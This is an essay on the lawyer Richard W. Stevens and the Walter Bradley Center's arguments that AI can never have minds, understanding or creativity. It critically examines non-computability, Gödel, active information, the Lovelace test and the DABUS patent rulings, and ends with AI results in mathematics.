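# Richard W. Stevens on artificial intelligence and human uniqueness

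## Stevens, the Bradley Center and their view of human beings

Richard W. Stevens is an American lawyer and author who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not have minds, understanding or creativity, and never will. He is a Fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. The Center belongs to the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that a designing mind best explains some features of living things. Most of Stevens's writing on AI appears in Mind Matters News, the Center's online magazine.

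Stevens came to the subject through software and then the law. He holds degrees in both fields, according to *Richard Stevens*, his author page at the Christian news site The Stream. He practised civil and administrative litigation in California and Washington D.C., and taught legal research and writing at the George Washington and George Mason law schools. His speciality was written work for appeals and for motions that ask a judge to end a case without a full trial. He also edited a book of jury instructions for the District of Columbia bar for 25 years, he said in the Mind Matters podcast interview *Can Lawyer Robots Solve Complex Legal Cases* (2023). He has written or co-written five books, and he speaks on the Bill of Rights, genocide studies and Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christian belief. He does not present himself as an AI researcher, and he relies on colleagues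 for technical arguments.

His articles fall roughly into two groups. Several of the earlier ones in the archive, Mind Matters' *Richard W. Stevens*, are about what he regards as software in living things. He argues that to fly, a bird needs a flight program in its brain as well as wings, and that random evolution does not write programs. He argues similarly about army ants that build bridges from their own bodies and a seabird that migrates from Wales to Argentina and back. The other group concerns law. In a 2021 series on *The Reasonable Robot*, a book by the lawyer and physician Ryan Abbott, he asked whether a robot could be arrested, hold a patent or pay taxes. More recently he has written for Mind Matters about chatbots that libel people, AI companies that train their models on copyrighted books, and a deepfake video of a dead man addressing the court at his killer's sentencing.

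Stevens's arguments about birds and patents share the premise that working software comes from a mind. From this he infers that a designer is behind an animal and that programmers are behind an AI system. In Mind Matters' *Can a Robot Hold a Patent?* (2021), he wrote that all AI systems that help to invent things had needed "extensive human intelligent design", so "the first cause is still the human".

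### The Center and its premise

The Discovery Institute announced the Center in June 2018 in Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI* (2018). The announcement presented a choice between seeing people as "unique creatures, bearing evidence of purpose in our making" and seeing them as "meat-clad robots" produced by chance and unguided evolution. It treated questions about the limits of machines as following from that choice. At the launch on July 11, Robert J. Marks read the opening remarks, *How Humans Can Thrive in a World of Increasing Automation*, on behalf of William Dembski, one of the main theorists of intelligent design, who could not attend.

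Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University in Texas, directs the Center, according to the Walter Bradley Center's *About the Center*. He has worked on neural networks for decades and once edited the field's leading engineering journal, so the Center's technical case comes from someone within computing. Its namesake, Walter Bradley, was an engineer and materials scientist who co-wrote *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984), which the intelligent design movement counts among its founding works. In a 2022 interview, Mind Matters' *Can a Computer Be a Person?*, Marks said the Center aims to promote AI as a wonderful tool but only a tool, and to push back against people who expect it to overtake human intelligence. He said there are "certain brick walls" that AI will never go through.

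The Center's mission statement commits it to studying AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Human exceptionalism is the view that humans differ in kind, not just in degree, from animals and machines, and have a unique moral worth. *What's at Stake in the Debate over AI* (2018), the Center's founding briefing paper, bases the idea on the Judeo-Christian teaching that humans alone among embodied beings bear the image of God, and cites language and moral agency as the abilities that set them apart. The view therefore combines a factual claim about human abilities with a moral claim about human worth. Evidence from machines can bear on the factual claim, but it is much less clear that it could bear on the moral one, since a person might hold that human life is sacred and also expect computers to outdo humans at everything.

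The wording "enduring truth" also puts the conclusion before the research. The briefing paper openly places the Center "firmly on the side" of humans who remain exceptional forever. Its claims about the evidence are more cautious, saying that "current indications" favour permanent limits on computers and that human creativity "appears" to be beyond computation. This doesn't make the arguments bad, but a reader should judge them one at a time and give little weight to the agreement among the Center's writers.

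Much of the background to this view comes from intelligent design. Its proponents argue that people ordinarily trace codes and machines to minds, that cells contain something like both, and that mutation and natural selection could not have produced them. They infer a designer, whom many, including Stevens, take to be God. Mainstream biologists reject this inference. They have worked out how selection can build complex structures through simpler working stages, while proponents of intelligent design have not produced a testable alternative account of what the designer did or when. In 2005, a US federal court heard expert witnesses from both sides in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* and ruled that intelligent design is not science, and biologists' opinion has not changed since.

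The Institute itself sees a connection between intelligent design and the Center's arguments about AI. In the notes to Intelligent Design the Future's *A Dose of Engineering Realism Over AI Hype* (2026), an episode that one Institute podcast borrowed from another, it told listeners that Mind Matters seldom discusses intelligent design outright but explores ideas "central to the theory", such as the nature of intelligence and the origin of information. Still, a person can reject intelligent design and accept much of what the Center holds about computers. The briefing paper cites in support the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, both of whom doubted on other grounds that running a program is enough for a mind.

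### What Stevens claims, and where he got it

Stevens made the claim that AI has no mind most directly in *Could Robots Be Programmed to Feel Ordinary Love?* (Mind Matters, 2025). The article discusses the British television series *Humans*, in which an android called Mia tells her owner, Ed, that she loves him. Stevens tested her declaration against the relationship therapist Harville Hendrix's theory that adults fall for partners who resemble the people who raised them, hoping these partners will heal their childhood wounds. Mia had no childhood, so she has no such wounds. Stevens wrote that her software may rank Ed's traits and steer her towards him, but that it "circles back to human creators' thoughts, not to computers' independent minds".

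The Hendrix comparison shows that an android's love would have a different origin from a person's, but not that the android would feel nothing. Stevens's stronger conclusion, that AI "cannot ever feel ordinary love", follows only if "ordinary" means "with the human history behind it". To show that an android could not feel love at all, he needs the premise about software and its makers, which is a separate argument.

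On understanding, his best example is a parking ticket. He told the story to Marks in the 2023 Mind Matters interview as an answer to DoNotPay, an app that billed itself as a robot lawyer and worked through a decision tree. As a new student at the University of California, San Diego, Stevens returned to his car about two minutes late and talked the attendant out of ticketing him. She filed the ticket anyway, perhaps by accident, and some months later he learned of a warrant for his arrest. California's vehicle code at the time made a ticket valid only if the officer had fixed it to the car. In court the attendant didn't remember him or the car, he told his story, and the judge found reasonable doubt. Some legal questions, such as whether a driver has a licence, are what Stevens calls a box check. His case depended on deciding whom to believe, which he said is "Not computable, not box check."

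He denies machines creativity mainly in his writing on patents. In his 2021 patent article, he grants AI only "the appearance of imagination and creativity". A year later he wrote about DABUS, a neural network system whose developer, Stephen Thaler, had named it as sole inventor on two US patent applications. The federal appeals court ruled against Thaler because "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being, and it declined to discuss whether machines can create. Stevens did address that question in Mind Matters' *US Federal court rules* (2022). He argued that DABUS could not even apply for its own patent, because it could do nothing that its makers had not prepared it to do, and he compared it to a shovel, which gets no credit for the hole a man digs with it. When Marks remarked, in Mind Matters' *Patents and the Creativity Requirement* (2022), that AI programs produce unexpected results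 all the time, Stevens replied that surprise depends on the person surprised, and gave the example of his grandchildren, who are surprised by all kinds of things.

Stevens openly takes most of his theory from others. In *Brain Surgeon Shows Why AI Can Never Become Human* (Mind Matters, September 2025), he wrote that AI systems lack "creativity, understanding and sentience". Marks had already called these three "untouchable human traits" in an article for AI and Faith. Stevens credits the explanation to Marks's book *Non-Computable You* (2022). Computers can only carry out algorithms, which are finite sets of step-by-step instructions. Marks compares them to cake recipes or driving directions. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can solve some problems. In the 1930s, for instance, Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine for every program whether it will eventually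 stop or run forever. Mathematicians call such problems "non-computable", and Marks applies the word to human traits such as feeling, as does Stevens.

Stevens adopts the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor's idea that the human mind is more than the brain. Egnor wrote *The Immortal Mind* (2025) with the journalist Denyse O'Leary, and draws on brain surgery, split-brain patients and near-death experiences. His position is a form of dualism, the view that the mind is not wholly physical. Its opposite is materialism, which Stevens defines as the view that everything we observe results from the interplay of matter and energy. Stevens uses Egnor's idea to counter the argument that if the brain is a physical machine and the mind is only what the brain does, then another physical machine might have a mind too. Dualism contradicts the second premise, but it does not by itself rule out conscious machines.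 The philosopher David Chalmers is a dualist of a kind and thinks that a computer with the right organisation could be conscious. To exclude machines, Stevens must also believe that the non-physical part of a mind belongs to humans and cannot arise in anything people build.

The third strand is Christian natural-rights thinking, which holds that people have rights because they are human, whatever a government or a majority decides. In *Why Don't Robots Have Rights?* (Mind Matters, 2022), Stevens traced these rights to John Locke, the Declaration of Independence and the biblical teaching that God made humans in his image. He concluded that robots have none, partly because they "lack a nature". This argument does not depend on the other two. If rights come from being human, it does not matter how clever or sensitive a robot is, and Stevens would not have to show that it is neither.

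No outside critic appears to have answered Stevens by name. The published replies address Marks, Egnor or the general argument that machines cannot have minds. Since Stevens borrows his main premises, a good reply to Marks or Egnor is largely a reply to him too. His own contribution, the lawyer's examples of witnesses and inventors, has gone mostly unexamined. In a 2018 forum thread about the Center's launch, *The Discovery Institute's Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, a friend of Walter Bradley's admitted to a "split reaction".

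### Experience and performance

The Center's writers use words like "mind" and "understanding" to make two different claims about AI, and they often fail to distinguish them. The first claim, about experience, is that an AI system feels nothing and has no inner life of the sort a person has when tasting a lemon. Philosophers call the felt qualities of such experiences qualia. Stevens once explained qualia using Christmas music. A physicist can describe a carol as vibrations in the air, but Stevens argued that its harmony and timbre are experiences in the listeners' minds. The second claim, about performance, is that people do some things that no AI system will ever do as well.

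Claims about what a machine can do need different evidence from claims about what it experiences. To check a claim about performance, someone sets the task and looks at the result, and one clear success disproves the claim that a machine will never do it. There is no agreed test for experience. A chatbot that reports pain may be in pain, or it may be reproducing what people write when they are, and the sentence alone isn't enough to tell which. Settling one kind of claim also doesn't settle the other, since a chess program doesn't need to enjoy winning in order to win.

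The 2018 briefing paper is a clear example of this mixture. It lists creativity, understanding, natural language and consciousness as human capabilities that will "forever escape computer performance". Consciousness is not a performance, but using natural language is, at least in part, and it no longer belongs on the list. Stevens began his 2025 article on robot love by observing that AI systems now imitate human conversation so well that people fall in love with them. A defender could reply that chatbots don't mean anything by the sentences they produce. That may be true, but it replaces the claim about performance with one about what, if anything, goes on inside them.

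The Center's two favourite arguments also support different conclusions. Holloway (2024), another of its fellows, relies on Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, matches Chinese questions against his files, and copies out answers so good that people outside think he speaks the language. Searle concluded that following rules is not understanding, and Holloway infers that computers "can never truly understand meaning". But the thought experiment assumes that the answers are excellent, so it gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any task. Turing's result, which Marks relies on, does limit what a program can correctly output, but taken alone it has nothing to do with feeling. The briefing paper moves from one argument to the other within a few lines.

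As Stevens tells it, the point of his parking-ticket story is that software could not do the judge's job of deciding whom to believe. This is a claim about performance rather than understanding, so it can be tested, and the human standard may be lower than he assumes. In the same conversation, Marks brought up *Talking to Strangers*, Malcolm Gladwell's book about misjudging people, and its finding that judges who look defendants in the eye are bad at telling who is sincere. Moreover, the program in the comparison was a decision tree, which is about as simple as legal software gets.

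At other times Stevens keeps the two claims separate. In January 2025 he reviewed *Soulless Intelligence*, a book by the engineers Bryan and Greg Trilli that denies that AI has a soul. In *Will AI See Humanity as Termites?*, Stevens (2025) accepted the Trillis' view that AI systems can outperform humans in many technical skills, but wrote that they "don't experience pleasure, they can only say they do." A year later, in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, he gave "AI systems never improve" as an example of a statement that really would be denialism. No benchmark or invention could refute this version of his view, which is narrower than the one in his articles on patents and robot lawyers, where he says what machines will be unable to do.

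## Arguments from theory: what computers cannot compute and where information comes from

The Center's writers make two theoretical arguments for permanent limits on AI. Marks argues from the mathematics of computation that no computer can have certain human traits. He and Dembski also argue that a program succeeds only by using information it did not create. Stevens makes a similar argument in his articles on patents. If either argument were sound, improving AI systems would not remove these limits.

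### Marks's argument from algorithms

Marks (2022), in *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable*, an excerpt from the first chapter of his book, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Computers run only algorithms.
2. Some human traits are not algorithmic.
3. So no computer can have those traits.

The first premise is hard to fault. Marks counts programs that use randomness as algorithms, much as a game of Monopoly follows fixed rules even though dice affect the outcome. A chatbot that picks its next word partly by chance is therefore still running an algorithm, and the process that trained it was an algorithm too.

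To support the second premise, Marks asks the reader to imagine biting into a lemon and then trying to convey the taste to a man born without taste or smell. The reader can describe the chemicals and the mechanics of the bite, but the man still won't know what the lemon tastes like. Marks says the goal is to duplicate the experience, which a description doesn't do. If words cannot give the taste to this man, he argues, software cannot give it to a machine. His second example is his own broken wrist. He had heard that setting a bone hurts, but when a doctor pulled his wrist straight, he learned how different feeling the pain was from hearing about it. A program might describe his pain, he writes, but could not duplicate it, so pain is "non-algorithmic".

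### The halting problem

The mathematical background is Turing's result about programs that stop and programs that run forever. To prove it, suppose someone has written a program H that takes any program and any input, and always correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever". Someone could then use H to build a second program, C. Given the text of a program, C runs H to find out whether that program halts when it receives its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", C loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", C stops.

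When C runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" for this case and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H was supposed to be right every time, but it is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

This establishes that no single program decides halting for every program and every input, though a program can get many easy cases right. It doesn't follow that people can do what H cannot. The computer scientist Winston Ewert shows how difficult that would be with the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 88 is 17 plus 71. A short program could check the even numbers one by one and stop at the first exception, so it halts only if the conjecture is false. Anyone who could decide halting for all programs could therefore settle the conjecture, which nobody had done when Ewert gave the example in 2025.

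Marks often compares the limits of computers to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with only a compass and straightedge. But people can't do that with those tools either. To show that humans differ from machines, he needs a further argument that the limits of computers don't apply to humans.

### Penrose and his critics

In a letter offering lectures to an engineering society, Marks (2026) wrote that his arguments echo Roger Penrose's and that Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind* had influenced him greatly. Penrose's argument, which the philosopher John Lucas had made in an earlier form in 1961, relies on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems. Gödel showed that if such a system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there is a true statement, usually called G, that the system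 cannot prove. Roughly, G is the statement "G has no proof in this system".

Lucas and Penrose reasoned that a computer doing mathematics is a formal system, so there is a statement, G, that it cannot prove but that a human mathematician can see is true. Because this holds for any computer proposed as a model of the mathematician, they concluded that the human mind is not a computer.

The standard reply, which Rapaport (2022) explains in *Will AI Succeed?*, is that Gödel's proof shows only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true. To assert G outright, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent, and Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A person may have good grounds for believing that a simple system is consistent, but nobody has shown that a person could know this about a system complicated enough to match everything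 a mathematician can do. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, adds that a second computer could prove the first one's G. Real mathematicians also make mistakes, so they may not be consistent systems themselves.

Most specialists think these replies succeed. In his preface to *Humans, Machines, and Gödel*, a 2020 issue of Studia Semiotyczne, the logician Roman Kossak wrote that the logic community had rejected both men's arguments after thorough analysis. In the same issue, Stanisław Krajewski proved that anyone who applies Lucas's method systematically ends up contradicting himself. The failure of these arguments does not prove that the mind is a computer. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either no algorithm captures the human mathematical mind or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. He could not prove either half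 separately.

Even if Penrose's argument succeeded, it would not support everything Marks claims, because it concerns the ability to recognise mathematical truths and would not show anything about lemons or broken wrists. Marks himself writes that all mathematical proofs are algorithmic, so on his view only the discovery of proofs might not be. Rapaport points out that to succeed at mathematics, AI only has to reach the same results as a mathematician by some computable method, without following the mathematician's intuition step by step.

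### Ewert's dissent

Ewert belongs to the Center's circle but rejects much of Marks's second premise. He studied under Marks at Baylor and wrote a book with him and Dembski. His chapter, "The Human Mind's Sophisticated Algorithm and Its Implications", appears in *Minding the Brain* (2023), which Marks co-edited. He explained the chapter in Mind Matters' *Dr. Winston Ewert* (2025), an interview that the Discovery Institute rebroadcast as ID the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026).

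Ewert separates conscious experience from problem solving, which he defines as anything that can be put as a question with an answer. He doesn't think computation can account for experience, since nobody supposes that the quadratic formula is conscious. He doesn't extend this view to problem solving. People can tell whether some programs halt but not others, which he points out is how a good but limited algorithm would perform. He thinks those who disagree are comparing people with today's algorithms when they should be considering every algorithm that could exist. On this point, he said, "I part ways probably with many of the other people in that volume".

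He dissents only about problem solving. He agrees with Marks about experience, and said it offers the best case for a non-algorithmic mind. His conclusions about AI are nearly as restrictive as Marks's. He argues that an algorithm can construct only algorithms less sophisticated than itself. If so, people could build AI that comes ever closer to them but never surpasses them, and an AI could not set off a runaway process by designing smarter successors. He also infers that something more intelligent made us, and that the chain of designers must end in one that is not an algorithm, which he thinks points towards God.

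The claim about construction is the weak step, because a builder can make something without being able to check it. Ewert argues that a builder must know that its additions are correct, and that no program for detecting halting can check one as good as itself. But Turing's proof provides a method for improving such a program. The method starts with a program D that is right whenever it answers but sometimes gives no answer, and builds C from D as before. When C runs on its own text, any answer from D would be wrong, so D never answers and C waits forever. The method then adds to D the fact that C, run on its own text, runs forever. The new program is correct wherever D was, and also on a case D could not answer. The method is a simple algorithm. It cannot prove that D was reliable, but if D was, the improved version is too.

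Unlike Marks's claim about the lemon, Ewert's argument has the merit of leading to a prediction. Ewert agreed that he would have to change his mind if runaway AI arrived, and AI's results in mathematics are relevant to his claim that machines will not surpass their makers.

### From "cannot be described" to "non-computable"

In mathematics, only functions are computable or non-computable. A function assigns an output to each input, and it is non-computable if no algorithm gives the right output every time. Halting fits this definition, since the input is a program with its data and the output is yes or no. The taste of a lemon does not obviously fit it. A function could map the acid on a person's tongue to the wince that follows, but Marks gives no reason to think it is non-computable, and a sensor with a few lines of code could compute a crude version. Marks thinks the machine lacks the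 feeling, to which Turing's theorem does not apply.

The man born without taste doesn't close this gap. He has a human mind but lacks the experience because he lacks the working senses. His case shows that hearing a description of an experience doesn't give a person the experience. Whether *running* a program could produce one is a separate question. The difference between describing and duplicating also applies in cases unrelated to the limits of computation. A weather model can describe a storm accurately without producing any rain, and we don't conclude from this that rain is non-computable.

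Marks could reply that this is his point, and that simulated pain is not pain, just as simulated rain is not wet. That is a serious position and may be right, but it is a view about what kind of physical or non-physical thing can have experiences, and it does not depend on Turing's work on computability.

Marks also draws conclusions about performance. He asks whether AI will ever replace attorneys, physicians, military strategists and design engineers, and replies "The answer is no". If felt experience never affects what a person does, a machine without it could do everything an attorney does. If it does affect what people do, perhaps because doctors who have been in pain treat patients better, the machine's lack of experience should show up in tests. Researchers could then measure the difference and find out whether other methods make up for it. The lemon example doesn't show how those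 tests would turn out.

Rapaport starts from the same point about definitions in arguing that cognition may be computable. Because computability is a mathematical notion, he argues, only a mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is non-computable, and no such argument has won general acceptance. He doubts that one could, because "cognition" is an informal idea and a proof needs exact terms. The sensible course is to take abilities such as language, vision and reasoning one at a time and see whether programs can do them. Rapaport claims only that there is no known logical reason why AI must fail, not that it will succeed.

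Rapaport allows one possible exception, qualia. He suggests that they may be computable but untestable, since nobody can inspect another person's experience, or that they may belong to a thinker's physical material rather than to its thinking, in which case AI could succeed at cognition without them. One of his examples, credited to his colleague Stuart Shapiro, is a computer with a pressure sensor. When a user hits it, its friendly manner turns curt, and at the next login it prints a complaint that the blow hurt. Rapaport leaves readers to decide whether receiving the sensor's signal is the computer's pain. Marks would say it obviously isn't, and most people would probably agree about a machine this simple, but they would be relying on intuition, and no theorem about algorithms supports their judgement.

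### Where a program's information comes from

The second theoretical argument is about search. Many computing problems amount to finding one of a few good items in a huge space of possibilities, like the combination that opens a lock. In *Conservation of Information in Search*, Dembski and Marks (2009) proposed a measure of how much help a program has in such a search. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and the assisted search with probability q, the *active information* is log₂(q/p) bits.

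Suppose the target is one item among 1,024, so a single blind guess succeeds with probability p = 1/1024. A hint raises the chance to q = 1/4. Then q/p is 256, or 2 to the power of 8, so the hint provides 8 bits of active information. This has the same effect as cutting the space from 1,024 items to 4. A misleading hint can make q smaller than p, which makes the active information negative.

Montañez (2016) proved in *The Famine of Forte* that helpful search strategies are rare. For any fixed search problem, at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of the possible strategies gain b bits or more, so at most one strategy in 256 gains 8 bits or more. It is therefore reasonable to ask why a program does far better than chance on a hard problem. Dembski and Marks answer that the information "results from the action of the programmer", who builds knowledge of the problem into the search.

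The formula doesn't support that answer, because it compares two probabilities and doesn't identify what caused the difference. Dembski and Marks's own example of the lock illustrates this. One way to beat blind guessing is to know something about the combination, for instance that every digit is even, which is worth 5 bits on a five-wheel lock. Another is to listen to the tumblers. Someone who programs a machine to listen has contributed a method, but the combination comes from the lock, and the programmer may never learn it. In this sense, Stevens may well be right that DABUS could do only what its makers had prepared it to do, but it could still have found something they did not know.

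Dembski had earlier used similar mathematics against evolution. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all search methods, including blind search, perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Dembski concluded in a 2002 book that natural selection could not produce complex organisms unless the necessary information was already in the process, and he held that such information comes only from intelligence.

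The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2007) showed what is wrong with this argument in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*. He explains that averaging over all possible problems is the same as assuming that each item's value is random and unrelated to the others. The theorem then amounts to little more than the fact that no method of turning over cards from a well-shuffled, face-down deck finds the ace of spades faster than any other. If living things were like this, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as disastrous as assembling a new genome at random, and given the human mutation rate, "none of us would be around". In reality, similar DNA usually gives similar results, so a process that keeps small improvements can build on them.

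Design proponents reply that this helpful order itself needs an explanation. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, generalize the argument by treating the choice of a good search as a second search, which needs information of its own. They have also defended the starting assumption that all possibilities are equally likely. Dembski (2009), in *New Dembski-Marks Paper*, posted the abstract of an article that bases this assumption on an eighteenth-century principle that people with no prior knowledge should treat all outcomes as equally probable. In the comments, the statistician Peter Olofsson objected that this principle would require anyone handed an unfamiliar deck of cards to assume that it was well shuffled.

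Häggström had already answered the argument about order in an earlier version of his article, where he wrote that similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature and that ordinary science is good at explaining why. The question of why nature has regular laws at all is old and reasonable, but it is about the universe as a whole and doesn't separate brains from computers.

The same is true of the no free lunch theorems, which cover every method of choosing what to try next, including a person's. A human turning over shuffled cards does no better than a machine. People do well in practice because the world is orderly and they have learned about it, and a computer can exploit that order too. In the notes to the ID the Future podcast episode *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), the Institute described Dembski's law as the principle that a search redistributes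 information from existing sources. Even if that is correct, a source does not have to be a mind and can be something like the shape of a lock or a record of the weather.

### Does computation mean anything without people?

Michael Egnor, the neurosurgeon from whom Stevens takes his dualism, makes a related argument that the mind is the opposite of a computer, because every thought is about something whereas computation has no meaning in itself. The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit disagreed on his blog. He noted that a mathematics program can sum the infinite series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … to π²/6, and asked who could deny that this answer has meaning. He also asked how short-term weather forecasts could be so accurate if the computations behind them meant nothing.

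Egnor (2020), in *Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist, doesn't know how computers work*, replied that the meaning in both cases belongs to the people involved. A programmer arranges for certain electrical patterns to follow others, and Shallit reads the result as an answer. The computer doesn't understand the answer, just as the paper and ink of a printed *Hamlet* don't understand the play. Egnor also imagined a pilot who sees stones on a beach that roughly spell "SOS". The stones are a call for help if castaways arranged them but mean nothing if a storm did.

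Shallit and Egnor are partly talking about different things. Shallit's forecasts show that a computer's states can track the state of the world, and they would still do so if nobody read the forecasts. Tree rings track a tree's age in the same way, although nobody put them there as a message. Egnor is right that tracking something is not the same as understanding it. But he needs to explain what else understanding requires and why a brain has it, since a brain is also a physical system whose states change according to laws. Shallit thinks the brain is a computer too. In *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016), he notes that people famous for mental arithmetic can multiply huge numbers but, in the histories he has read, have never been able to split a 100-digit number into two large prime factors. They excel only at tasks for which fast algorithms are known. This is modest evidence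 for his view, since a mind that was not a computer might find the same tasks hard.

Egnor accepts that his argument also applies to brains. In another reply to Shallit, he wrote that brains don't learn either and that only minds do. His argument about meaning therefore depends on his belief that the mind is more than the brain, which he bases on evidence from surgery and patients.

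## Evidence from machines and from brain patients

As well as theoretical arguments, Stevens and Marks cite programs that seem less creative when examined closely, and patients whose minds have survived brain damage. Stevens says comparable damage would disable a computer.

### The Lovelace test

In the Turing test, a machine passes if a person exchanging text messages with it takes it for a human. The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord thought that programmers could pass this with tricks, and with Paul Bello and David Ferrucci he proposed a harder test of creativity. They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. Marks, in *Machines with Minds?*, an excerpt from his book, gives the conditions in a note. An artificial agent A, designed by a person H, passes if and only if:

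1. A produces some output, o.
2. A did not produce o through a fluke hardware error, and can repeat the process that led to it.
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

In the main text, Marks uses a looser version, in which a program passes if it does "anything outside of what code was programmed to do". The two versions can give different results, because a designer may be unable to explain how a program did the job it was built for.

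One example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. During the match it made a move that experts called ingenious and unlike anything a human would play. Marks accepts that its programmers probably did not foresee the move, but he still fails AlphaGo because they had trained it to play Go and that is what it did.

Marks's other case comes from work he did for the US Office of Naval Research with Ben Thompson of Penn State. They simulated a square room in which predators called bullies chased and killed prey called dweebs. An evolutionary search went through thousands of possible rules of behaviour to find those that would keep the last dweeb alive as long as possible. Under the winning rules, one dweeb led all the bullies round the room in circles while the others huddled in a corner. When the bullies finally killed it, the survivors scattered, and soon another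 dweeb became the decoy. Nobody had written self-sacrifice into the code. Marks still counts this as a failure, because he and Thompson had told the computer to look for strategies that prolonged the swarm's life, and it found one. In another excerpt, he credits such results to the programmer who chose the set of solutions to search. But a set can be easy to define and very hard to search. For example, anyone can define the set of all 800-page books in English, but that does not amount to writing one of them, such as *Middlemarch*.

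Marks also gives examples of what would pass. The dweebs might have turned on lone bullies and killed them, which was not among the programmed strategies. AlphaGo might have beaten all comers at Parcheesi, or trash-talked or psychoanalysed Sedol to gain an advantage. In a 2020 conversation with Bringsjord, partly transcribed in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*, Marks suggested that AlphaGo would be creative if it played checkers without extra programming. Bringsjord called that mere problem-solving, since Go and checkers have the same formal structure. He wanted a machine to write a good novel without using stored passages.

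Today's general chatbots do much of what Marks listed. They can explain the rules of Go, taunt an opponent on request and play simple games from a description of the rules, all without a separate program for each task. Marks could answer that their training covered all this. The Center's magazine, Mind Matters, made that argument about GPT-3, an early language model, in an item listed on its *Lovelace test* archive page. The item attributed GPT-3's interesting replies to the programmers' intent. But if training counts as programming, and an intention as broad as "respond well to whatever people type" covers every good response, then no trained system could pass. Marks comes close to accepting this when he writes that the dweebs will never attack because the ability is not in the code. On that reading, a machine's failure is not evidence about the machine, because the definition guarantees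 that it will fail.

The formal version is more useful, and modern systems have a better claim to meet it. Developers can describe how they trained a neural network and trace every multiplication inside it, but they often cannot explain why it gave one answer rather than another. Bringsjord conceded that critics could quote his own complaint about "black boxes" against him. He replied that Go is a simple task in the mathematical sense, because we know that an algorithm for perfect play exists, even if it would take too long to run. This may be a good reason to discount AlphaGo, but it adds a fourth condition to the original definition.

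The computer scientist Georgios Mappouras also has doubts about the test. On Marks's podcast, he discussed its limitations and contrasted it with his own proposal from the paper *Turing Test 2.0*. He doesn't rule out creative machines and wants a test that could detect one. The third condition makes that difficult because the verdict depends on what the designer knows. The same output would stop counting as creative if researchers later worked out how the network produced it.

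### What the patent court decided

Stevens found support for his view of machines in *Thaler v. Vidal*, the 2022 ruling against Stephen Thaler's DABUS. Thaler had applied for patents on a drinks container and an emergency light. The judges wrote that the case might seem to call for an inquiry into the nature of invention, but that "we do not need to ponder these metaphysical matters" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Can't Be an "Inventor" Under the U.S. Patent Act*), and they decided only what the statute meant. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2022) noted that earlier decisions in the dispute were based on "conception", the forming of an invention in the mind, and had held that only human minds do this. The appeal court didn't discuss conception.

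Stevens quoted the disclaimer in his Mind Matters article and then concluded that whatever DABUS produced was its engineers' work, which the court had avoided saying. He also emphasized the court's remark that nothing in the record showed an AI system could form beliefs, since Thaler had signed the forms on DABUS's behalf, but the judges said in the same sentence that they were not deciding the question. Congress could amend the Patent Act to allow machines as inventors, but neither that change nor the present wording would affect how creative DABUS is.

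Stevens has better support for his claim that Thaler might have got his patents by naming himself as the inventor, since the court left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. But he was wrong that courts in Australia and South Africa had approved Thaler's application. According to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022), South Africa's patent office granted the patent, and the Australian court ruling in Thaler's favor was reversed on appeal in 2022. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case in April 2023, as National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Holds That AI Cannot Be an "Inventor"* (2023) reported.

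### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a better test of machine creativity than patent law, because everyone agrees that people need creativity to find deep proofs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying that if a human had submitted the paper to a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation".

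Marks responded that month in the Mind Matters article *What AI Has and Hasn't Solved Recently in Math* (2026). He calls the result "jaw-dropping" and finds it even more astonishing that nobody had trained the model specifically for mathematics. By his 2022 standard, a program would be creative if it did something outside its training. The new article does not mention the Lovelace test. It distinguishes "horizontal" innovation, which combines known ideas, from "vertical" innovation, which needs a flash of genius. Marks classes the unit-distance result as horizontal because the model applied existing tools from another field. His examples of vertical innovation include Newton's calculus and Claude Shannon's information theory. He promises to concede when AI has the equivalent of a true flash of genius, but he doesn't explain how anyone would recognise one, and he admits that the boundary can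 be fuzzy. Newton's calculus itself built on earlier methods for finding tangents and areas.

That promise was soon tested. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI system, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians announced the next day that they had verified the proof with several proof-checkers.

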